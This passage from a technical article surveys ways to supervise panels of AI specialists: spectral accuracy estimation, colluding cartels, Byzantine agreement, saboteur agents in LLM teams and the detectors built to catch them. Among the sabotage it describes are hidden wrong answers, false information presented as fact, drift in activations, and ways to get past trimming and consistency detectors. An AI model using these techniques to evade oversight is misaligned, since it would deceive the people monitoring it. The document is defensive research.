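At least ten of the findings that passed came from one model alone. GLM-5.3 had six validated issues in one library that neither of the other models found. Claude Mythos had 25 passes and can have shared at most 21 issues, so it alone found at least four more. The total of 42 passes does not by itself prove that lone findings were right. Echo could credit one issue to each model that found it, so the 21 shared issues could account for up to 43 passes. A layer that weighted models by reliability might also have discarded some of the lone findings, because GLM-5.3 was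 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*.

Disagreement means less here than on MMLU. Two models that choose different answers to a multiple-choice question cannot both be right, since it has only one right answer, but two models that list entirely different flaws in a large program can both be right, since it can contain many. A model that leaves a flaw off its list has not necessarily examined that code and found it safe. SRLabs, a security consultancy, likewise found that each model it tested caught different classes of vulnerability, and that even a much smaller second model extended the coverage.

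Some of the missing overlap may be random variation between runs, because Echo ran each model only once per package. In a test by Snyk, which sells a competing kind of code scanner, nearly half of the vulnerability reports that came only from language models appeared in just one of five identical scans. A governance layer that compares single runs could count this variation as disagreement between models.

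The models did contradict each other about one flaw in a package with more than 350 million monthly downloads. GLM-5.3 rated it Critical and Claude Mythos rated it High, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not count it as a bug because the documentation already described the behaviour. Echo's test put it at Low. The disagreement was a good reason to run the test, but choosing any of the three models' answers would have been wrong.

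Echo used the models' severity ratings to decide what to test, and never tested findings rated Medium or Low. One of those findings was a previously known flaw that Claude Mythos had rated Medium.

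## Finding bad classifiers from agreement patterns alone

Several of the methods above need some cases with known answers, either to choose a measure or to learn how much weight to give disagreement. A governance layer may have no such cases, only a long record of what each specialist answered. In 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated doctors' error rates without knowing the true diagnoses. Their procedure starts from a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. It can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a more direct method for classifiers that answer yes or no, which estimates how good each classifier is from how its answers vary together with those of the others.

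### From covariance to accuracy

Answers are coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and *Y* is the true answer. A specialist is right on a share *s* of the cases where the true answer is yes, and on a share *t* of the cases where it is no. Its *balanced accuracy*, *p*, is the average of *s* and *t*. The *class imbalance*, *b*, is the share of true yeses minus the share of true noes, so it is 0 when the two are equally common.

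The specialist's average answer is *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, on the yes cases and 1 − 2*t* on the no cases. The first average exceeds the second by 2(*s* + *t* − 1), which equals 2(2*p* − 1). Since *Y* is higher by 2 on the yes cases, the specialist's average answer is a constant plus (2*p* − 1)*Y*.

Two specialists have a positive covariance if they answer yes to the same cases more often than their separate rates of answering yes would produce by chance. Assume that they err independently once the true answer is fixed. Among the yes cases alone, their answers then have no covariance, and the same holds among the no cases. All of their covariance must come from both answers moving with *Y*, so it is (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1) times the variance of *Y*. Because *Y*² is always 1 and the average of *Y* is *b*, that variance is 1 − *b*². This gives the formula that Parisi and colleagues use:

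covariance = (1 − *b*²)(2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

For example, suppose three specialists have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and *b* is 0. Their values of 2*p* − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The covariance is 0.48 for the first and second, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. A governance layer can measure these covariances without knowing any correct answers. It can then calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, where the values for the second and third specialists cancel out. The square root is 0.8, so the first specialist's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

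This works because the covariance between two specialists is the product of two numbers, one for each specialist. A table with this structure is a *rank-one matrix*. Only the off-diagonal entries have this structure, since a specialist's covariance with itself follows a different formula. With many specialists, the layer finds the numbers that best fit the whole table (its leading eigenvector), which is why the method is called spectral.

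If *b* is unknown, this calculation gives only a ranking. If 80% of the true answers were yes, *b* would be 0.6 and every covariance would shrink to 64% of its former size. A layer that still used *b* = 0 would put the first specialist at 0.82 instead of 0.9, but would rank the three correctly. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) recovers *b* as well, by measuring how the answers vary together three at a time. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) still uses this improved method, with the same independence assumption, on particle-collider data.

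The layer also needs a long record of cases. With 600 cases, the estimate of the 0.24 covariance in the example would typically be off by about 0.04. An estimate of 0.20 would raise the first specialist's estimated accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94.

Once the layer has estimated each specialist's accuracy *p*, it can weight that specialist's vote by 2*p* − 1. Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 83.4% of the time, which is worse than the best specialist alone. The weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the first specialist outvotes the other two together and the system is right 90% of the time.

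The method doesn't use stated confidence, so a specialist can't improve its rating by sounding sure. But the method rates specialists rather than single answers, so the rating, like a past error rate, would miss a planted backdoor that affects only a few cases.

### Inverted answers and the missing sign

The layer can use the signs of the covariances to identify a specialist that is worse than chance. If the first specialist starts giving the opposite of its usual answers, perhaps because of a sign error in its training objective, its accuracy falls to 0.1 and its 2*p* − 1 becomes −0.8. Its covariances with the other two specialists become negative, while the covariance between those two stays positive. The layer can then reverse the first specialist's answers to restore its 90% accuracy.

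Reversing every classifier's answers does not change the covariances between classifiers, because the two sign changes in each covariance cancel. The covariances therefore fit two opposite sets of accuracies equally well. Parisi and colleagues choose between the two sets by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

| What has happened | True accuracies | Covariances (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Estimated accuracies |
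|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| First inverted | 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 | −0.48, −0.32, 0.24 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 |
| First and second inverted | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.48, −0.32, −0.24 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 |
| All inverted | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |

When two of the three classifiers are inverted, the layer marks down the only good one. A small outside check can prevent this. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) point out that for three independent classifiers, knowing whether yes is the correct answer in more than half of the cases or less than half is enough. If the split is even, a few known answers would be enough.

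### Cartels

Parisi and colleagues also consider a *cartel*, a group of classifiers whose predictions follow a shared target instead of the truth. Predictions can then vary together through either the truth or the cartel's target, so each covariance is a sum of two products instead of one, and the table has rank two. If the target is unrelated to the truth, the table splits into two blocks, with zeros for every pair of an honest classifier and a cartel member.

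The weighted vote follows whichever block is stronger. When yes and no are equally common, a block's strength is the sum of its members' values of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is a member's accuracy, measured for colluders against the cartel's target. Five honest specialists who are each 75% accurate have a strength of 5 × 0.5², or 1.25. Three colluders who each match their target 80% of the time have a strength of 3 × 0.6², or 1.08, so with enough cases the weighted vote ignores them. If they match it 90% of the time, their strength rises to 1.92, and the vote follows them and ignores the five honest specialists. Closer coordination makes the colluders' block stronger but also easier to detect.

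In the paper's simulations, 100 classifiers answered 600 questions, with accuracies spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. The most accurate classifier got the largest weight in at least 80% of runs and was among the top five in more than 99%. This was also true when 33 of the 100 belonged to a cartel whose target was unrelated to the truth. When the cartel made up 20% of the classifiers, the weighted vote was still nearly perfect, while the majority vote was much less accurate.

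Those cartels were loosely coordinated, since each member matched the target only 70% of the time. Even so, the 33 colluders had an average strength of about 5.3, compared with 6.3 for the 67 honest classifiers. By the same formula, a cartel of about 37% of the classifiers would have overtaken the honest ones, and the paper confirms that every method fails once the cartel is large enough.

A second pattern in the covariances can arise without collusion. Parisi and colleagues ran 33 standard machine-learning algorithms, none designed to collude, on 17 real datasets. On the datasets where a typical algorithm barely beat chance, the strongest pattern accounted for 51.4% of the total on average and the next for 15.0%, similar to what a cartel would produce. On two other datasets, drawn from company emails and music tags, many algorithms made identical errors.

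### When specialists share errors

The calculation depends on the specialists making independent errors. In the earlier example, their accuracies were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the first two begin to make many of the same mistakes, so that their covariance rises from 0.48 to 0.70, the first one's estimate becomes √(0.70 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.966, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.98. The second's estimated accuracy rises to 0.86. The third's falls to 0.67, although its actual accuracy hasn't changed and its errors are still independent. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) proves in general that when two sources share errors, the method underestimates the accuracy of the independent third.

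A simpler description of the same data shows what has happened. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two yes-or-no classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and they err together at a rate *e*₁₂, their agreement rate is

*a* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

Before the change, the first two specialists agreed on 74% of cases and were both wrong on 2%. A covariance of 0.70 corresponds to 85% agreement when yes and no are equally common and equally difficult, so the equation gives a joint error rate of 7.5%. The second specialist now makes three-quarters of the first one's mistakes, and the method mistakenly counts the extra agreement as skill.

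If errors are independent, *e*₁₂ is *e*₁ × *e*₂, and three agreement rates are enough to find three error rates. The same sign is still undetermined, because replacing every *e* with 1 − *e* leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj object that the product rule can fail even when classifiers err independently within each class. For example, if two classifiers each miss 20% of the yes cases and none of the no cases, and the classes are equal in size, each has an error rate of 10%, but they err together on 2% of cases instead of 1%. The objection is sound, but the rule does hold when either classifier has the same error rate on both classes.

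If classifiers' errors aren't independent, three classifiers have seven unknown error rates (one for each classifier, one for each pair erring together, and one for all three erring together) but only four agreement rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. Platanios and colleagues pick the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. They tested this on NELL, a system that learned from web pages whether a phrase names, say, a river or a fruit. Its classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, yet the estimated error rates were off by only 0.49 percentage points on average. When the researchers assumed full independence and used three of the four classifiers, the estimates were off by 2.8 points on average. On a harder task with brain scans, the method that minimizes dependence was off by 4.4 points with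 eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

These results are encouraging, but favoring independence is wrong when specialists share a blind spot. The three specialists described earlier are each 90% accurate and make the same mistake on 5% of cases. They are unanimous on 85.8% of cases and split two to one on the rest. Three independent specialists, each about 95% accurate, would be unanimous equally often. If the specialists make as many errors on yes cases as on no cases, every pattern of votes is also equally common in both trios. The spectral method and the method of Platanios and colleagues would therefore both estimate the first trio's accuracy at 95% per specialist, missing the blind spot completely. A longer record would not help, because no calculation on the votes alone can distinguish the two trios.

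### What a larger panel can reveal

A layer with at least four specialists can test for some shared errors. If a fourth independent specialist with an accuracy of 0.75 joins the original three, its covariances with them are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. In a rank-one table, the covariance of specialists 1 and 2 times that of 3 and 4 must equal the covariance of 1 and 3 times that of 2 and 4. Here both products are 0.096. If shared errors raise the covariance of specialists 1 and 2 to 0.70, the first product becomes 0.14 and the two no longer match. The mismatch doesn't show whether specialists 1 and 2 share errors or 3 and 4 do, but adding a fifth independent specialist would show which pair it is.

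Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, built a method on such comparisons. They assume that the classifiers fall into groups, that each group follows its own hidden source, and that the sources err independently. For each pair of classifiers, the method adds up the mismatches over every choice of two others, and a high total suggests that the pair belongs to the same group. They tested it on data from a competition to detect DNA mutations, with more than 100 classifiers from laboratories around the world. The classifiers were strongly dependent on one another, and the map of groups computed without labels resembled the one computed from the true answers.

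The test needs some classifiers that don't follow the same hidden source as the others. If every classifier follows it, all the products match again and the table has rank one. The layer would then estimate how closely each specialist follows the source, and that estimate would be wrongly treated as the specialist's accuracy. Language models trained on similar text could come close to this situation.

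Sometimes the estimates are impossible. If the first two specialists in the original trio erred together on 9.5% of cases, their covariance would be 0.78 and the first would get an estimated accuracy of 101%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses such failures as a diagnostic. The paper derives exact formulas for three independent classifiers and rejects any trio for which they give meaningless results, such as the square root of a negative number. A majority vote can't expose the problem this way because it always yields a believable accuracy for each voter. But the formulas give impossible results only when classifiers share many errors. The 98% estimate was also badly wrong, yet it looked plausible. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that even small correlations remain hard to handle.

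### Alarms that assume nothing about independence

Logic alone can sometimes prove that a specialist is failing, regardless of how its errors relate to the others'. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this to language models that grade other models' work. The user sets a required accuracy, and the alarm checks whether all the judges could meet it for each possible count of each answer type in the unknown answer key. If they could not meet it for any of these counts, at least one judge must be failing.

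Suppose two judges mark the same ten answers as right or wrong, and each must be correct on more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones. The first judge marks only one answer wrong, so it can meet the requirement only if at most one answer is actually wrong. The second marks only one answer right, so it can meet the requirement only if at most one is actually right. Both can't be true of ten answers, so at least one judge fails the requirement and the alarm sounds. The alarm doesn't show which judge failed, or whether both did.

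Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj tested the yes-or-no version on real judgments. Three models graded 281 answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to arithmetic problems. To pass, a model again had to grade more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong answers correctly. Mistral Large marked 27 answers wrong, so it could pass only if fewer than 54 were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 wrong, so it could pass only if more than 187 were. Both conditions could not hold, so the alarm sounded for this pair. Both models were failing: Mistral Large had caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo had accepted 21 of the 44 right ones.

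The third judge, Claude Haiku, marked 146 answers wrong and met the requirement. The alarm did not go off when it compared Claude Haiku with Mistral Large, because both judges could have met the requirement if PaLM 2 had got anywhere from 12 to 53 answers wrong. Here, too, a rough outside fact would have helped more than another judge. Anyone who knew that PaLM 2 had got at least 54 answers wrong could have proved that Mistral Large was failing from its 27 marks alone.

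The main demonstration in the 2025 paper contains a mistake. Two graders compared 25 pairs of model outputs and marked each pair as a win for model A, a win for model B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that, given their totals, at least one grader must be less than 50% accurate on some label. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) repeats the example with a threshold of 46%. Neither claim follows from the published counts, so this example should not have triggered the alarm, although the alarm's logic is still valid. An answer key with 6 wins for A, 15 wins for B and 4 ties fits every recorded pair of grades and allows both graders to be right on at least two-thirds of the pairs with each label.

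The simple version of the alarm also misses a great deal because it uses only each judge's totals. With two labels and a 50% requirement, it goes off only if the totals differ by about half the number of cases. Suppose one judge marks four of ten answers as wrong and the other marks the remaining six as wrong. They disagree on every answer, but their totals are too close to set off the alarm. A version that compares the judges answer by answer would catch this, because only one of them can be right on each answer, so they cannot both be right more than half the time.

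Even a true alarm may have a cause other than a bad judge. It proves only that no answer key would let all the judges meet the requirement, and some questions may have no correct answer. In the dataset behind the 25 comparisons, human experts agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a disputed answer key as another judge, so that an alarm can also raise doubts about the key.

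When the judges all give identical answers, no version of the alarm can go off at any threshold. Those answers could all be correct, and the alarm cannot rule this out.

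## A hostile agent inside a team of language models

Most of the methods so far assume that a specialist's errors don't depend on how the governance layer looks for them. A hostile specialist can choose its errors to evade the detector. It can state high confidence, give plausible reasons, and answer every case correctly except the few that matter to an attacker.

Suppose honest specialists are wrong on 2% of cases, and a hostile one is just as able but deliberately gives a wrong answer on one case in 200. Its error rate is about 2.5%. A governance layer would need more than 3,000 cases with known answers before the gap between 2% and 2.5% reached two standard errors, and by then the hostile specialist would have given at least 15 deliberate wrong answers. Judged by error rate, a less able honest specialist that is wrong on 3% of cases would look worse than the hostile one.

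The attackers in the experiments below were cruder and usually interfered with every task. The experiments used teams of *agents*, here language models that exchange messages before settling on an answer. Besides casting its own vote, a hostile agent can therefore change its teammates' answers, which the colluding classifiers described earlier could not do.

### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many hostile members a group can tolerate and still agree. In the problem, generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may tell one general to attack and another to retreat. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

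Three generals cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they act alike if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports having been told "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat, so a traitorous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

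A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still holds two correct versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors. This limit applies to unsigned messages, and a group whose members sign messages in a way nobody can forge can cope with any number of traitors. Engineers now use *Byzantine* for a component that may behave in any way, and *Byzantine fault tolerance* for a system's ability to withstand such components.

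These conditions ensure that the loyal generals agree, but not that they are right. A loyal general's report will reach the others unchanged, even if it is mistaken. If every loyal general underestimates the enemy, they will all act on the same underestimate. Signatures don't prevent this, because a loyal general can sign a mistaken report.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a "bad plan", a term they left undefined because it is hard to formalize. They suggest a majority vote. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and they argue that neither choice could then be called bad. That argument doesn't hold for questions with one right answer. A group of seven specialists that includes two traitors is large enough to guarantee agreement, but if the five honest specialists split three to two in favour of the right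 answer, the traitors can vote for the wrong one and make it win four to three.

The one-third limit matters most when agents have to agree among themselves. If every specialist reports to one trustworthy governance layer, no specialist can send conflicting reports to different recipients. A majority of honest, correct specialists is then enough, but the whole system depends on the governance layer.

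### Language models that fail to agree

The 1982 result proves that a suitable procedure exists, but language models left to negotiate may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. No number was better than any other. In 600 runs without a hostile agent, the team succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its prompt did not mention hostile agents, but in 59.1% when the prompt warned that some might be present, even though none were.

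Adding one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones made success even rarer. The honest agents usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number.

A simple filter can restore agreement among honest agents when hostile ones disrupt it. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents to agree on a number while hostile agents tried to prevent it. In one set of ten trials with two hostile agents, the honest agents agreed only once, although under the classical limit 15 honest agents can tolerate seven hostile ones. Before each honest agent sees the proposals, the filter discards the highest and lowest, removing as many at each end as there are hostile agents. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. It also worked when the experimenters overestimated the number of hostile agents.

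However, the hostile agents had instructions to propose numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removes, and they did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by staying within the range of honest proposals.

### How many hostile agents a team can tolerate

Some methods appear to tolerate teams in which far more than one-third of the agents are hostile. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report success with six "malicious" agents out of seven. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to more confident agents. One version uses each agent's stated confidence, and the other estimates confidence from the model's internal state. When all seven agents could communicate directly, the second version raised average accuracy from 14.29%, or one agent in seven, to 100%.

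The six "malicious" agents in Zheng and colleagues' study were weaker models trying to answer correctly. The study used only ten questions per task, chosen because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong. The result shows that confidence can distinguish one able model from six less able ones, but it is weak evidence about deliberate deception.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested CP-WBFT on a team of four strong honest agents, two weaker ones, and one agent that gave poor answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 common-sense questions, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% after they consulted the others.

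Lee and colleagues propose that agents ignore each other's stated confidence. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards up to a fixed number of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. On the same kind of test, the strong agents' accuracy fell only slightly, from 83% to 82%.

| Method | Hostile share | What the hostile agents did | Result |
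|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT, internal confidence (Zheng and colleagues) | 6 of 7 (86%) | Answered normally, using a weaker model | 100% accuracy on ten questions |
| CP-WBFT, stated confidence (tested by Lee and colleagues) | 1 of 7 (14%), plus two weak agents | Gave poor answers with full confidence | Strong agents fell from 85% to 17% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus (Lee and colleagues) | 3 of 7 (43%) | Gave poor answers with full confidence | Honest agents fell from 100% to 93% |
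| Trimming extreme values (Anand and Pappas) | At least 8 of 23 (35%) | Proposed extreme numbers | Agreement in nearly every run |

Each test used at most one kind of hostile behaviour, so these shares do not disprove the classical limit, which has to hold against the worst possible traitor.

The third row is also less impressive than it looks, because the four honest agents, all GPT-5.6 Sol, solved every problem in a mathematics competition before they consulted the three hostile ones. A majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, and discussion made the honest agents slightly worse. The method mathematically guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but agents that share a blind spot may all give a high score to the same wrong answer.

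Knowing what share of hostile agents a team can tolerate also means little if an attacker can add members. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such teams, points out that any claim about this share depends on who can join and whether agents can create new ones.

### Hidden sabotage in *Who's the Mole?*

A hostile agent that gives extreme numbers is easier to spot than one that seems helpful. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of hidden sabotage. The hostile agent argued for a plausible but worse answer, presented false information as established fact, moved the discussion to a different question, or prolonged it with needless detail. Its messages stayed fluent and fitted its assigned role.

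The researchers put one such agent at a random position in teams of GPT-4o-mini models. In the decentralized teams, all members discussed the task as equals and voted. In the centralized teams, a coordinator assigned the work and a validator checked the results. The layered teams had a chain of command, with an analyst at the top, specialists below and a validator at the bottom. Each team answered 100 questions from each of six datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic, biographies and programming. Without a hostile agent, average accuracy was 75.8% in the decentralized and layered teams and 70.7% in the centralized ones. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

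| Hidden behaviour | Decentralized | Centralized | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a worse answer | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Presents false information as fact | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Changes the question | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Prolongs the discussion | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

False information hurt decentralized teams the most, probably because no agent was responsible for checking it before it spread. Their accuracy on programming tasks fell from 84% to 55%. Prolonging the discussion hardly affected accuracy but increased token use, by 68% for decentralized teams on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

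On average, layered teams lost more accuracy than centralized ones under three of the four behaviours, and changing the question cut their accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 94% to 69%. These averages don't support Xie and colleagues' description of layered teams as highly robust.

When the hostile agent changed the question in decentralized programming teams, accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, so adding members did not reduce its influence. A larger group of independent voters would normally outvote one bad member more easily, but these agents read each other's messages before voting. Some of the decline may be due to size alone, since the agents in the number game also agreed less often in larger groups.

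### Detecting the saboteur from its messages

The paper's detector, AgentXposed, uses a language model to score each agent's personality from its messages. The scores run from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average from their starting values, the detector asks it follow-up questions modelled on the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation, and checks whether the scores change further.

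Xie and colleagues report F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged agents that are hostile, with *recall*, the share of hostile agents that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 100. AgentXposed scored between 64.75 and 80.52 on the hidden behaviours. It did best against agents that argued for a worse answer in layered teams, catching 77.5% of them, and 83.8% of its flags were right. It did worst against agents that prolonged decentralized discussions, catching only 56.3%. Undisguised attacks were much easier to detect, with F1 above 89 in centralized teams.

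These scores come only from conversations about MMLU questions, where false information lowered teams' performance by 6 to 9 points. It is unknown how well the detector works on programming, where the same behaviour lowered decentralized teams' performance by 29 points. The detector looks for changes from an agent's baseline, so an agent that is hostile from its first message has a hostile baseline and may not drift far enough to trigger the questions. An attacker who knew the method could try to behave consistently throughout.

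After a governance layer detects a hostile agent, it still has to select a response. When the researchers removed agents that argued for a worse answer, accuracy recovered by around 10 points in several settings. On programming tasks, however, teams did worse after the removal than with the hostile agent in place, perhaps because they needed the extra member. Reminding the agent of its role and task raised accuracy on those tasks by 2 to 4 points.

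Checking messages for false statements would not catch every saboteur. Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false belief. They also note that a monitor can support claims only about interactions it can observe, so a monitor that reads only one agent's messages may miss a pattern spread across several agents.

### Detecting it from internal activations

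An agent's internal computation may look abnormal even when its words look normal. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, a detector that uses these numbers. AcMAS records the final layer's activations at the last token of each response and averages them over runs known to be normal. It then flags an agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction from that average.

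Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard under three kinds of attack on five datasets. The attacks were hostile instructions disguised as ordinary requests in common-sense questions (CSQA) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K), misleading tool outputs (InjecAgent), and false information planted in an agent's memory (PoisonRAG and HotPotQA). G-Safeguard and BlindGuard treat the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, and look for abnormal patterns in it. The false-positive rate is the share of normal agents that a detector wrongly flags. The ranges below cover all five datasets.

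| Detector | Agents work in rounds: AUROC | False positives | Agents work at their own pace: AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.987–0.995 | 4–6% | 0.976–0.988 | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.906–0.943 | 20–26% | 0.614–0.706 | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.781–0.822 | 30–35% | 0.503–0.552 | 52–56% |

The graph methods rely on messages arriving in regular rounds, so they did much worse when agents worked at their own pace. AcMAS checks each agent separately, and its performance hardly dropped. It also kept an F1 score above 0.90 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when up to half of the agents were compromised.

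Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem when hostile agents are rare. If one agent in a team of 20 is hostile, and the detector catches 95% of hostile agents and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, about half of the agents it flags will be normal. The harm from a false flag depends on how the system treats the flagged agent. AcMAS keeps the agent in the team, shifts its activations back towards the normal average and generates its response again. On HotPotQA, where five agents had different jobs, teams using AcMAS finished 96% of tasks, compared with 68% for G-Safeguard, which isolates suspected agents. A task counted as finished if the team produced any final output, right or wrong.

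AcMAS, the method from Xu and colleagues, requires access to the model's internals, so a governance layer cannot use it on a specialist that it reaches only through a company's online service. An attacker who runs the specialist could also send false activations. The normal average has to suit the task, and performance drops in a new domain until the detector has some normal runs from it. The paper leaves for future work the case of attackers who gradually shift their activations to avoid detection.

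AcMAS also detects departures from normal processing, not wrong answers. An honest specialist that makes its usual mistake may produce perfectly normal activations.

### One input that misleads several models

An attacker may not need to corrupt any specialist, because an input built to mislead one model often misleads others, according to the NIST taxonomy. The Byzantine limit is then satisfied, since no specialist is a traitor, but they all report the same wrong answer, as they might after reading the same corrupted document. Voting can even help the attacker. Suppose an input has an independent 30% chance of misleading each of three specialists. It misleads the majority 21.6% of the time, so voting gives some protection. If the chance for each specialist is 60%, the input misleads the majority 64.8% of the time, and the team is easier to mislead than any one member.

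## Separately built programs and models that fail on the same cases

Specialists can make the same mistake without an attacker, even when their builders never communicated. Software engineers ran into this problem with *N-version programming*, a technique from the 1970s. Separate programmers write N programs from one specification, all N run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. The system can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

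### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar points, evaluate 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After each had passed 200 random acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a trusted reference program.

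Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail.

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

With independent failures, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reworks the data. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

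*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the observed number of joint failures, *n* is the million inputs, and *P* is the probability that at least two programs fail on an input if failures are independent. Any *z* above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51.

Voting would still have helped. Based on the counts in the table, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenth of the average program's failure rate. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

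Some of the shared faults were ordinary gaps in knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both schools, so a shared university course does not explain the pattern.

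### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students. They argued that the experiment tested a casual development process that used classroom programmers, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own study at UCLA, in which programs written in six languages had very few identical faults.

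Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their programs before the 200 cases, which served only to screen programs for the experiment. The UCLA program was also small, at 1,288 lines, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which would reduce diversity. More importantly, the critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

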